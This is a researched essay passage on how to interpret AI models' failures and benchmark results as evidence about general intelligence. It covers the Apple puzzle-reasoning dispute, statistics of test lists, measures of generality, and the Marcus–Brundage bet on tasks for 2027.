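A fair comparison between people and programs sometimes needs different test materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly once the piece gets too small. A program's accuracy also dropped suddenly when the pieces were chosen for it. Programs had seemed to decline gradually when experimenters tested them on the pieces that worked best for people.

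One failure survived this kind of scrutiny. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine did little or no better than guessing. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. The task had only two possible answers, and ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks. Firestone concluded that those networks probably differed deeply from people.

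Firestone was asking whether machines resemble people, which is a separate question from whether they are intelligent. But the method is useful for both.

### Letters, tokens and practice

Counting letters, for example, can mislead a tester. Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The word "strawberry" may arrive as two or three numbers that don't show which letters are inside, so to count them the model must have learned in training how each piece is spelled. A person who had only heard the word would have a similar problem.

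A wrong letter count is therefore weak evidence that a model can't count. A tester can check by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the tokens probably caused the error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the splitting of text into tokens, the format of the prompt and limits on the output among the things that affect performance.

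Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing ability. One of their examples also involves counting. One team found that models matched average people on puzzles such as what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. When other researchers shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, and these researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first team replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar order, which the models did badly without a program to help. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

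Practice can affect performance as much as the task does. One study found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects across several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when Andrew Lampinen later put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

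A model may also fail because it has no room to write out its steps, like a student who can solve a problem on paper but not in their head. One process can also interfere with another. Nanda's small network, for example, still relied on memorised answers after it had developed a general way to add.

These explanations are easy to abuse. Someone who dismisses every failure as a performance problem can never be proved wrong, just like a critic who answers every success by asking for a harder test. The best of these explanations have been tested and held up. Lampinen proposed that the models lacked practice, then gave them some and measured the difference.

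### How bad are people's mistakes?

In 2022 Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked the GPT models. She got 73 percent right and GPT-3 got 63 percent. If these were the 15 questions from his retest, the difference was only one and a half questions. One child and such a short list can't show that GPT-3 reasoned about as well as five-year-olds in general. But Alexander was making the narrower point that a healthy child can fail some of these questions without lacking whatever part of the mind models the world. One child is enough to support that, provided she understood the questions.

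Alexander's next example comes from the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one of them that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. He added that he could believe an old man who had been there and seen a white one. Another peasant, told there were no camels in Germany, guessed that a German city would have camels if it was large.

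Alexander inferred that people learn to solve such problems in a culture with a tradition of abstract thought, and are not born able to. The interviews are only weak evidence for this. He took them second-hand, from a transcript edited for clarity, and the man's answer about the bears states a sensible rule about whom to believe. The man may have been able to draw the conclusion but unwilling to rely on a stranger's premises. The interviews are better evidence that people can give a wrong answer because they have a different idea of what the question is for.

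Alexander's strongest example, which he mentions only in passing, is the Linda problem. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been a student activist, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was also a feminist. Most people chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The evidence comes from controlled experiments on many educated adults, not from one child or an edited transcript. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, but the problem still shows that intelligent people make elementary mistakes on questions where the wrong answer is tempting.

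Observers usually forgive people for such mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against ignoring people's slips in grammar while expecting near-perfect scores from models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the tendency to measure other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that this tendency threatens comparisons between people and neural networks.

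But it can be fair to judge the same mistake differently in a person and a machine. According to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that we can infer a person's general competence from one impressive performance, but not a machine's. The same applies to mistakes. Someone who gets the Linda problem wrong can probably still run a household and follow an argument, so we have good reason to call the answer a slip. We may have no such evidence of an unfamiliar model's general competence.

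### Does the kind of mistake matter?

Marcus can still object to the kind of mistakes chatbots make, even if he grants that people make mistakes too and that newer chatbots make fewer. A child who wrongly answers a question about mixed fruit juice is unlikely to say that the drinker is now dead, as GPT-3 did. It was also hard to predict which wording of a question GPT-3 would answer correctly.

Unpredictable mistakes are harder to guard against than predictable ones. Suppose two bookkeepers each get 5 percent of their sums wrong, but one makes mistakes only on very long columns and the other makes them anywhere. An employer can check just the long columns for the first, but has to check everything the second one does. The second may also have a weaker grasp of arithmetic, though a distracted expert could make the same scattered mistakes.

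The strangeness of a mistake is weaker evidence, because odd answers can have ordinary causes, like the fixed list of labels that led to the "crossword puzzle" answer. People also have odd ideas when they aren't fully awake. Shortly before his wedding, Alexander dreamed that his bride didn't turn up and that he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests, which seemed sensible to him at the time.

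Steven Pinker gave a different reason to care about the kind of mistake. He separated the scientific question of whether the human mind works like GPT-3 from the engineering question of how to build better machines, and he saw Marcus and Davis's examples as tests of the scientific one. If a model fails at something people do easily, that is evidence that people do it some other way. He saw further evidence in the amount of training, estimating that GPT-3 learned from as many words as a person would hear in 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years.

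Neither fact shows that a machine can't become as capable as a person, since aeroplanes can fly without doing it the way birds do. The two questions are related, as Pinker acknowledged, because a missing mechanism might also explain why a model fails. But someone who wants to know what a chatbot can do should count a strange mistake and a familiar one equally, unless the strange one predicts more failures.

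*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a kind of mistake that does predict more mistakes. For example, a model correctly explains that the first and third lines of a verse should rhyme, then completes the verse with a word that doesn't rhyme. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts, which the models defined correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then measured how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly. This "potemkin rate", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, was high for every model.

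This result rules out the explanation that the model didn't know the concept's definition, or at least couldn't state it. It also shows that a good definition from these models is poor evidence that they understand the concept. Students can also recite definitions they can't use, so teachers don't assume a student understands the quadratic formula until they have seen the student apply it a few times. But applying a concept can require other skills, such as hearing which words rhyme, so each wrong application still has to be checked for another cause.

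### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most extensive dispute about what failures show began in June 2025, when a team at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before answering, on four kinds of puzzle that it could make steadily harder.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes

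2ⁿ − 1

moves. That is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but every model's accuracy fell almost to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the exact method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the tower with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee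 and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

The first prominent reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding a solution. Apple dropped these puzzles from a revised version of its paper in November, noting that the models had already mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

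*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across a river in a four-person boat but had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, so the number of passengers was a poor measure of difficulty.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the answers were too long. At about ten tokens a move, the 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000 that Apple allowed, but the 13-disk solution takes 82,000. The models failed on much smaller puzzles, so Lawsen suggested that they were choosing to stop. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the models typically made a wrong move around move 40, long before the end.

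Two experiments tested the objection about output limits by removing the need for a long answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still ran into trouble at about eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move and see the result before choosing the next, but its performance collapsed no later than when it had to give the whole solution at once. Output limits therefore can't fully explain the failures.

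Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. This shows that they could state the method, but a model could have memorised a program, since programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and online. Apple had ruled out programs because it wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves.

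### Small errors in long tasks

A score can drop suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. That is 73 percent for five disks, 8 percent for eight and about 1 in 30,000 for ten.

This simple account doesn't quite fit Apple's results. A first error at around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 1 in 40, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk tower less than half the time. Claude almost always solved it, so it must have made more errors per move on longer puzzles.

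Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. They suggest that a model slightly misjudges which parts of the text matter at each step, and that these small errors build up as the text gets longer until one of them changes the answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise and one for how many ways the model can plausibly go wrong. When the second number is 2, the formula for accuracy reduces to

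*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* is the noise and *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200, although nothing about the model has changed. Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with the results of three models on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. It usually fit well, though it failed completely in one case.

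If they are right, the models know the method but can't carry it out reliably for long. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on what reasoning includes. A patient person with a wooden set can make 255 correct moves, because the pegs always show the current position. Su and colleagues gave their model much the same help, and it still failed. So Apple found a real weakness, even if "collapse" exaggerates what happens inside the model.

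### What did later models do?

Researchers soon worked around the weakness by splitting the puzzle into tiny steps and giving them to separate calls to a model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that this system correctly solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. People designed the system, so they deserve much of the credit, but the result shows that the model could do the individual steps.

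Newer models also got further without such help. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80 percent of the time overall. It solved logic puzzles up to the sixth level of difficulty but only the easiest level of Sudoku. Utsho and colleagues argue that a sudden drop in accuracy is a sign of crude shortcuts, since real reasoning should get worse gradually. But their paper also includes the calculation in which a steady rate of small errors produces a steep drop, which is a reason to doubt their argument.

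By October 2026, some of these limits had changed again. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April three leading models solved none of the 200 puzzles in each of three difficult sets. In October, newer models almost always solved the hard puzzles in one of those sets, a variant of Sudoku, although the researchers had changed the puzzles in the meantime. On another set, Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of room on 14 of 50 puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra returned nothing on 6 because of errors in the service that ran it, so many of the failures were not wrong answers.

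Even a missing answer can show how a model failed. In *Darmok* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon attempted championship cryptic crosswords 21 times. It filled in the whole grid correctly in 15 attempts and hit its output limit in the other 6. A larger limit might have helped, but in those six attempts the model had also kept going back over one or two hard clues without settling on an answer.

### Design, domain and wording

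Song and colleagues sort language models' reasoning failures into three classes. Some come from a model's design or training and affect many kinds of task. Others are specific to a particular domain, and the rest appear when somebody makes a small change to a question. The table gives an example of each from their survey and a way to check for it.

| Source of the failure | Example | How to check |
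|---|---|---|
| Design | Earlier information in a prompt interferes with later updates | Look for the same trouble in unrelated tasks |
| Domain | Poor predictions of how other people will behave | Test many questions in that domain and some outside it |
| Wording | A moral judgement changes when the question is slightly reworded | Ask the same thing in several ways |

The classes of failure overlap. For example, models tend to give too much weight to what comes first in a prompt. Song and colleagues trace such biases partly to the models' design, but a user would notice them as sensitivity to wording. Marcus sorts failures into six classes by subject, such as physical and social reasoning, so his classes don't show the cause either.

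Design failures support Marcus's argument best, because they should keep coming back until the design changes. The trouble with long tasks looks like a design failure, since it affected several models and very different puzzles. A failure that disappears when the tester rewords the question suggests that the model has the ability but uses it unreliably, which may be just as bad for someone who depends on the answer.

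### When is one failure strong evidence?

A failure is strong evidence when a system with the ability would hardly ever fail that way. If a stranger who claims to be a chess grandmaster moves a rook diagonally, one move is nearly enough to refute the claim. Losing a queen to a careless mistake is much weaker evidence, because grandmasters occasionally do that. The odds that a system lacks an ability change after a failure as follows:

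odds after = odds before × (chance of failing without the ability ÷ chance of failing with it)

Suppose we start with even odds that a system has an ability, and a system without it would fail 90 percent of the time. If a system with the ability would fail only 2 percent of the time, one failure makes the odds 45 to 1 that the ability is missing. But if an awkward format would make even a system with the ability fail 60 percent of the time, the same failure makes the odds only 1.5 to 1.

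Nobody knows these percentages for a real chatbot, but a tester can make the failure more informative by meeting some conditions:

- The system has everything it needs, including clear instructions, room to work and a form of input and output it can handle.
- The task requires little besides the ability in question, and people do it easily under similar conditions.
- The tester chose the question before seeing the answer. Anyone who tries a thousand questions and publishes the worst answer has probably found a rare slip.
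- The failure remains when the tester rewords the question or gives the system examples and other help. Repeating the same prompt isn't enough, because the same obstacle could cause every failure.

The networks that couldn't tell same from different come close to meeting all of these, since the task was simple, the answers were easy to give and a million examples didn't help. That is a strong case against those networks, but weak evidence about a language model with a different design and training.

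## Can a finite list of tasks or failures prove anything about general intelligence?

No finite list of successes can prove that a machine has general intelligence. A list of failures can prove that it doesn't only if the list includes a task that any generally intelligent system could do. Either list can still be strong evidence if nobody picked the tasks to suit a conclusion and the machine's makers couldn't prepare for them.

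### What can one failure refute?

A single failure refutes the claim that a machine can do every task. But no person can do every task, so that is a poor standard for intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with programs that are not particularly hard to write. They think we feel general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

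Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

"General" doesn't usually mean "universal". A general store doesn't stock everything, and people can do well across a wide, open-ended range of tasks even though they can't find their way by echoes as bats do.

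The claim that a machine does well across a wide range of tasks is harder to settle. One failure doesn't refute it, because a machine can do well in general and still fail at something. No finite number of successes proves it either, because there are always more untested tasks. To refute it, a critic has to show that the machine fails across a large part of the range.

### Are any tasks necessary for intelligence?

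One failure would show that a system lacks intelligence if intelligence required the ability to do the failed task. We can rule out most tasks as requirements by finding an intelligent person who can't do them. Someone blind from birth can't say what is in a photograph, and a four-year-old can't do long division. An adult who never learned to read can't count the r's in "strawberry" on a page. More than a quarter of the people who answered Opper's car-wash question chose to walk.

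Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that intelligence doesn't require a body that can move, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But they also define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objected that some of those tasks involve movement. The word "almost" partly answers this objection, because a system that can't move may still meet the definition. But its failures at tasks that involve movement should count against it.

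Broad abilities are more plausible requirements for general intelligence than particular tasks. A system that could never learn anything new, however much help it had, would hardly count as generally intelligent. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) proposes 23 requirements, including a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. Bakshi keeps a requirement only if a system without it would fail across a substantial class of subjects. This test is meant to exclude features that humans merely happen to have.

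This criterion is sensible but hard to apply. As Bakshi acknowledges, humans are the only example of general intelligence we can study, so we can't look for other intelligent systems that lack the proposed feature. A critic also needs a task that reveals whether a system has the feature. A chatbot's wrong answer about a car wash, for example, doesn't show that its words have no connection to cars.

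### What would 300 passes show?

Suppose somebody collects a huge pool of tasks and draws 300 at random, and a machine passes them all. If the machine failed 1 percent of the tasks in the pool, its chance of passing all 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. More generally, after *n* passes and no failures, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported more than 30 operations without complications. A surgeon with 60 such operations might still have a complication rate of up to 5 percent.

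The limit gets smaller with more tests but never reaches zero. Shieber calls this statistical rather than logical proof, because there is always some chance of a misleading sample. Even a monkey hitting keys at random could produce a sensible conversation. Shieber thinks the difference between the two kinds of proof is too small to matter in practice.

The choice of pool matters much more. If all the tasks are school examination questions, 300 passes are little evidence that the machine can give advice on moving a piano. A machine can also have a low overall failure rate and still fail every task of a certain kind. If such tasks make up half a percent of the pool, there is a 22 percent chance that the 300 tasks will include none of them.

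### What does a search for failures show?

Critics don't usually draw prompts at random. They search for failures and publish the ones they find. If a machine is right 99.9 percent of the time and a critic tries 10,000 typical prompts, the critic should expect about ten failures. A much worse machine would produce the same number in an afternoon:

| Prompts tried | Failures found | Share of right answers |
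|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% |

Someone who reads only the ten failures can't tell which row describes the machine. The critic could help by reporting how many prompts it took to find the failures. But if the critic mostly tried tricky prompts, that number would show only how often the machine fails on tricky prompts.

The search can also involve many people. If ten million people each send one prompt a day to a machine that fails once in a million prompts, they will find about ten failures every day. People will share the funniest failures far more often than they share correct answers.

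Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The reports can still alert regulators to a danger that the original trials missed.

A list of failures refutes the claim that a chatbot never makes such mistakes, and it may help researchers find a common cause. In a job where one mistake could kill somebody, knowing that the mistake is possible may be enough to reject the chatbot. But to show that the chatbot lacks general intelligence, a critic needs to know how widely it fails.

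### What happens once a list is public?

Publishing a list lets the makers train for it, and then the calculation with 300 passes no longer works. Suppose a machine fails 20 percent of the tasks in a pool. A tester publishes 300 of them, and the makers train the machine on those 300 until it passes them all. The calculation would suggest a failure rate below 1 percent, but the machine may still fail nearly 20 percent of the other tasks in the pool.

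Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that AI companies improve their models with known benchmarks in mind, while benchmark designers know what current models can do. Leading models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, and researchers replace it within months. A published list of failures loses its value as a test in the same way, because a company's success in fixing ten listed questions is weak evidence of how its model will do on the next ten.

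Testers can avoid part of the problem by asking new questions. *The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, recommends testing machines in ways their designers have not seen or planned for, just as researchers keep test data separate from training data. Turing's own test allows this because the judge can ask about anything and base each question on the last answer, which leaves the makers no list to train on.

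A chatbot's makers can guess what kinds of questions judges will ask, even without seeing the questions. Judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment mostly made small talk, so a company could prepare a model for that. A judge's questions also aren't a random sample of tasks, since a friendly judge may avoid anything difficult and a hostile one may ask only trick questions.

### Would it help to measure generality instead?

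Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality. Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, they argue, and tests of it predict practical performance poorly. For example, the models that do best on Chollet's ARC puzzles are not always the ones whose answers people prefer. They define a model's generality as its average performance over an environment of tasks, *Q*:

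generality = average of *f*(*t*) for tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*t*) is the model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1. Because *Q* can include new tasks as they appear, the definition doesn't depend on a permanent list.

In one thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second tries to give a robot a single quality of "athletic intelligence", but no such quality suits all three sports. The third trains a robot for the best average performance across all three sports, and succeeds.

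The successful engineer also had a list, and polo was on it, so the example doesn't show that an engineer can do without one. That engineer's robot might still fail at tennis. Dhar and colleagues accept that testers must choose "a diverse and representative sample of tasks", but Marcus and Alexander could easily disagree about which tasks are representative.

Their mathematical argument also takes *Q* for granted, because it assumes that the tester draws tasks independently from *Q*. Under that assumption, they calculate that testing a model on *n* tasks instead of one makes the estimate of its average about √*n* times more accurate, so 100 tasks would make it ten times more accurate. Their final formula also lets extra questions about one task make up for a lack of other tasks, but testing a robot in more handball matches won't show whether it can play polo.

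Two models can have the same average even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a measure of how a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty. This is relevant to chatbots because Marcus complains mainly about failures on easy questions.

But under their formula, a model that can do only the easiest tasks counts as more general than one that can also do many harder ones, because the first model's successes are less spread out. Testers would therefore also have to report how difficult a task the model can manage. They would need to agree on what "difficult" means, since long multiplication is hard for most people but easy for a calculator.

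Replacing the word "intelligence" with "generality" therefore leaves much of the dispute unresolved. Critics and defenders of chatbots already mean something close to generality by "general intelligence". The definition does make clear that a score on a fixed list can only estimate generality, and only if the list is representative of the other tasks.

### General at which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this machine is AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much time and computing the machine may use. The term "human-level" doesn't supply these details, because people differ in age, schooling, culture and available tools. Majumdar also rejects judging a machine by its worst task, since anyone could ruin its score by adding one task it fails.

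The proof that generality depends on the mix of tasks supposes a machine that is good at chess and bad at cooking. The machine passes if every task is chess and fails if every task is cooking. The proof is correct, but neither mix contains a wide range of tasks. It doesn't show that our verdict would change between two mixes that each contain thousands of different tasks.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a machine from counting as AGI. The theorem actually requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks and a machine fails 1 percent, somebody would have to make a modest change to disqualify it, replacing just over 4 percent of the tasks with ones it always fails.

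Majumdar further claims that no finite set of observations can settle whether a machine meets the definition for every possible mix. This is too pessimistic about clear cases. If a machine fails a share ε of the tasks, the chance that *n* random tasks include none of its failures is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A machine that fails 5 percent of tasks has about a 1 in 5 million chance of passing 300 in a row. A finite test can therefore easily detect a machine that fails often, but it can't reliably distinguish one whose failure rate is just below the allowed limit from one whose rate is just above it.

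Some of the disagreement about chatbots arises because people have different tasks in mind. A defender may be thinking of ordinary requests, while a critic is thinking of questions written to trap a machine. The best model in Wu and colleagues' test fell for nearly half of the traps, but that score doesn't measure how well it handles ordinary requests. If each side said which tasks it meant, they might find they agree about the results.

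### Intelligence as a cluster of abilities

Many people treat general intelligence as a cluster of abilities with no sharp boundary. Chen and colleagues take this view, and Daily Nous quotes them as saying that there is no "bright line" test but that we can still recognise clear cases. A person has general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel to replace the split between "narrow" and "general" systems with five levels. A system at the lowest level can master one task, such as a single game, and a system at the highest can do everything humans can do with their minds.

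On this view, being generally intelligent is like being well educated. Well-educated people know a lot about many subjects, but no particular subject is required, and neither is an exact number of subjects. An exam in ten subjects can identify some people who are clearly well educated and some who clearly aren't. For someone in between, more questions will reveal more about what the person knows, but may never settle whether to call them well educated.

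Each success on a list of tasks is some evidence that a machine is generally intelligent, and each failure is some evidence that it isn't, but usually no single item is decisive. Two people could agree on everything a machine can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. More tests wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it would be about how to use the term "AGI".

A short list of tasks can represent the whole cluster of abilities only if those abilities tend to go together, as they do in people. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single shared factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in their scores, and psychologists call this pattern general intelligence.

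Krakauer looked for the same pattern in 39 language models and 14 benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks had complete results for 19 models, and one shared factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in those results. Some of this may come from the models' history rather than from how they work, since newer models tend to be better at everything and companies train them on much of the same text.

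The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, the shared factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later figure comes from four models, so Krakauer treats it as provisional. If the decline is real, a good score in mathematics is now weaker evidence of a model's other abilities, and testers need a more varied list of tasks.

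The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, gave another reason to want more evidence from a machine than from a person. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but it would not be if many people had spent a long time making imitations. He argued that, similarly, answers that are good evidence of intelligence in a person may be poor evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce such answers.

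Chen and colleagues, whose article Maudlin was criticising, argue that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. But we also know that other people have brains like ours, so Maudlin is right that the same answers can be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine. This is a reason to test machines more thoroughly, especially on questions their makers didn't expect. Similarly, a shopper who suspects that an apple is fake can cut it open and taste it, which will expose most fakes that look real.

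## How have lists of tasks fixed in advance fared by the end of 2026?

If people write down a list of tasks before machines can do them, neither side can quietly change the standard later. But the same model can do very well on one list and poorly on another. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 99.9 percent on a benchmark of unfamiliar games under the more favourable of two setups. On a set of freelance projects, it matched a professional only about 21 percent of the time. The best-known bet on a list of this kind has another year to run.

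### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus made the bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

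At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17 percent chance. Both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the stakes are smaller than they look.

Marcus had proposed the tasks in 2023 and 2024, and the two men left out any that need a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may tailor a system to a task with modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

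| Task | Relevant evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Marcus's similar "comprehension challenge" still had no full version in 2025 |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Only a forecast: a 99 percent chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 |
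| 3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Models invent facts less often than they did, but still do it |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Models have beaten several games, including a challenge in one newer than their training data |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | A judge fined two New York lawyers in 2023 over a brief with cases invented by ChatGPT, which says little about newer models |
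| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by working with a non-expert | Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, with faults |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | AI-made story games are on sale, but had not matched a good human one by August 2026 |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | The same story games are the nearest comparison |
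| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | An OpenAI model solved a famous problem in mathematics |
| 10. Turn proofs from mathematics papers into a form that a computer can check | Astra did this for that solution |

The evidence on mathematics changed quickly. In April 2026, the best score on ArXivLean, a benchmark in the proof-checking language Lean, was 17 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra then put the proof into a form a computer could check. The tenth task still requires more than one success. Marcus and Brundage later made it easier by limiting it to proofs that rely on theorems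 already in formal libraries, but suggested a system should get 20 papers out of 20 right. For the ninth task, the judges must decide whether solving a famous problem also shifts a paradigm.

A claim about video games has also been quickly overturned. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives *Pokémon* as an example of a game that the leading models can't beat. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, has beaten *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. It has also completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its training data ended. Beating a few games is still well short of beating "almost any" game.

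Judging the programming task may be harder than attempting it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is about large software projects whose results are easy to check. The browser and the compiler also had very exact specifications, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and the agents built them "not perfectly". But the bet requires bug-free code and allows for a user who can't write a specification. Running a program a few hundred times can't show that it has no bugs, so the verdict could depend on how hard the judges look for one.

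The evidence on writing is less direct. On a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for Sol to 51 percent for Astra, while OpenAI reported 4.2 percent for Astra on its own test. Neither test involved writing an obituary with reliable sources available. For fiction, *Hurtling through 2026* reviews one person's forecasts with the help of two AI models. Both models' assessments were that no AI had yet made an original visual novel or text adventure that met the forecaster's standard.

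Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten tasks are ones we might expect of ordinary adults, two need an expert's ability, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. A system has to do at least two of the hardest four to reach the eight that Brundage needs to win the bet. He would lose if it did only the other six, even perfectly, although hardly anyone can do all six. So while eight successes would be good evidence of general intelligence, stopping at seven would not be good evidence that a system lacks it.

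According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also expected that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if no system did any of them.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

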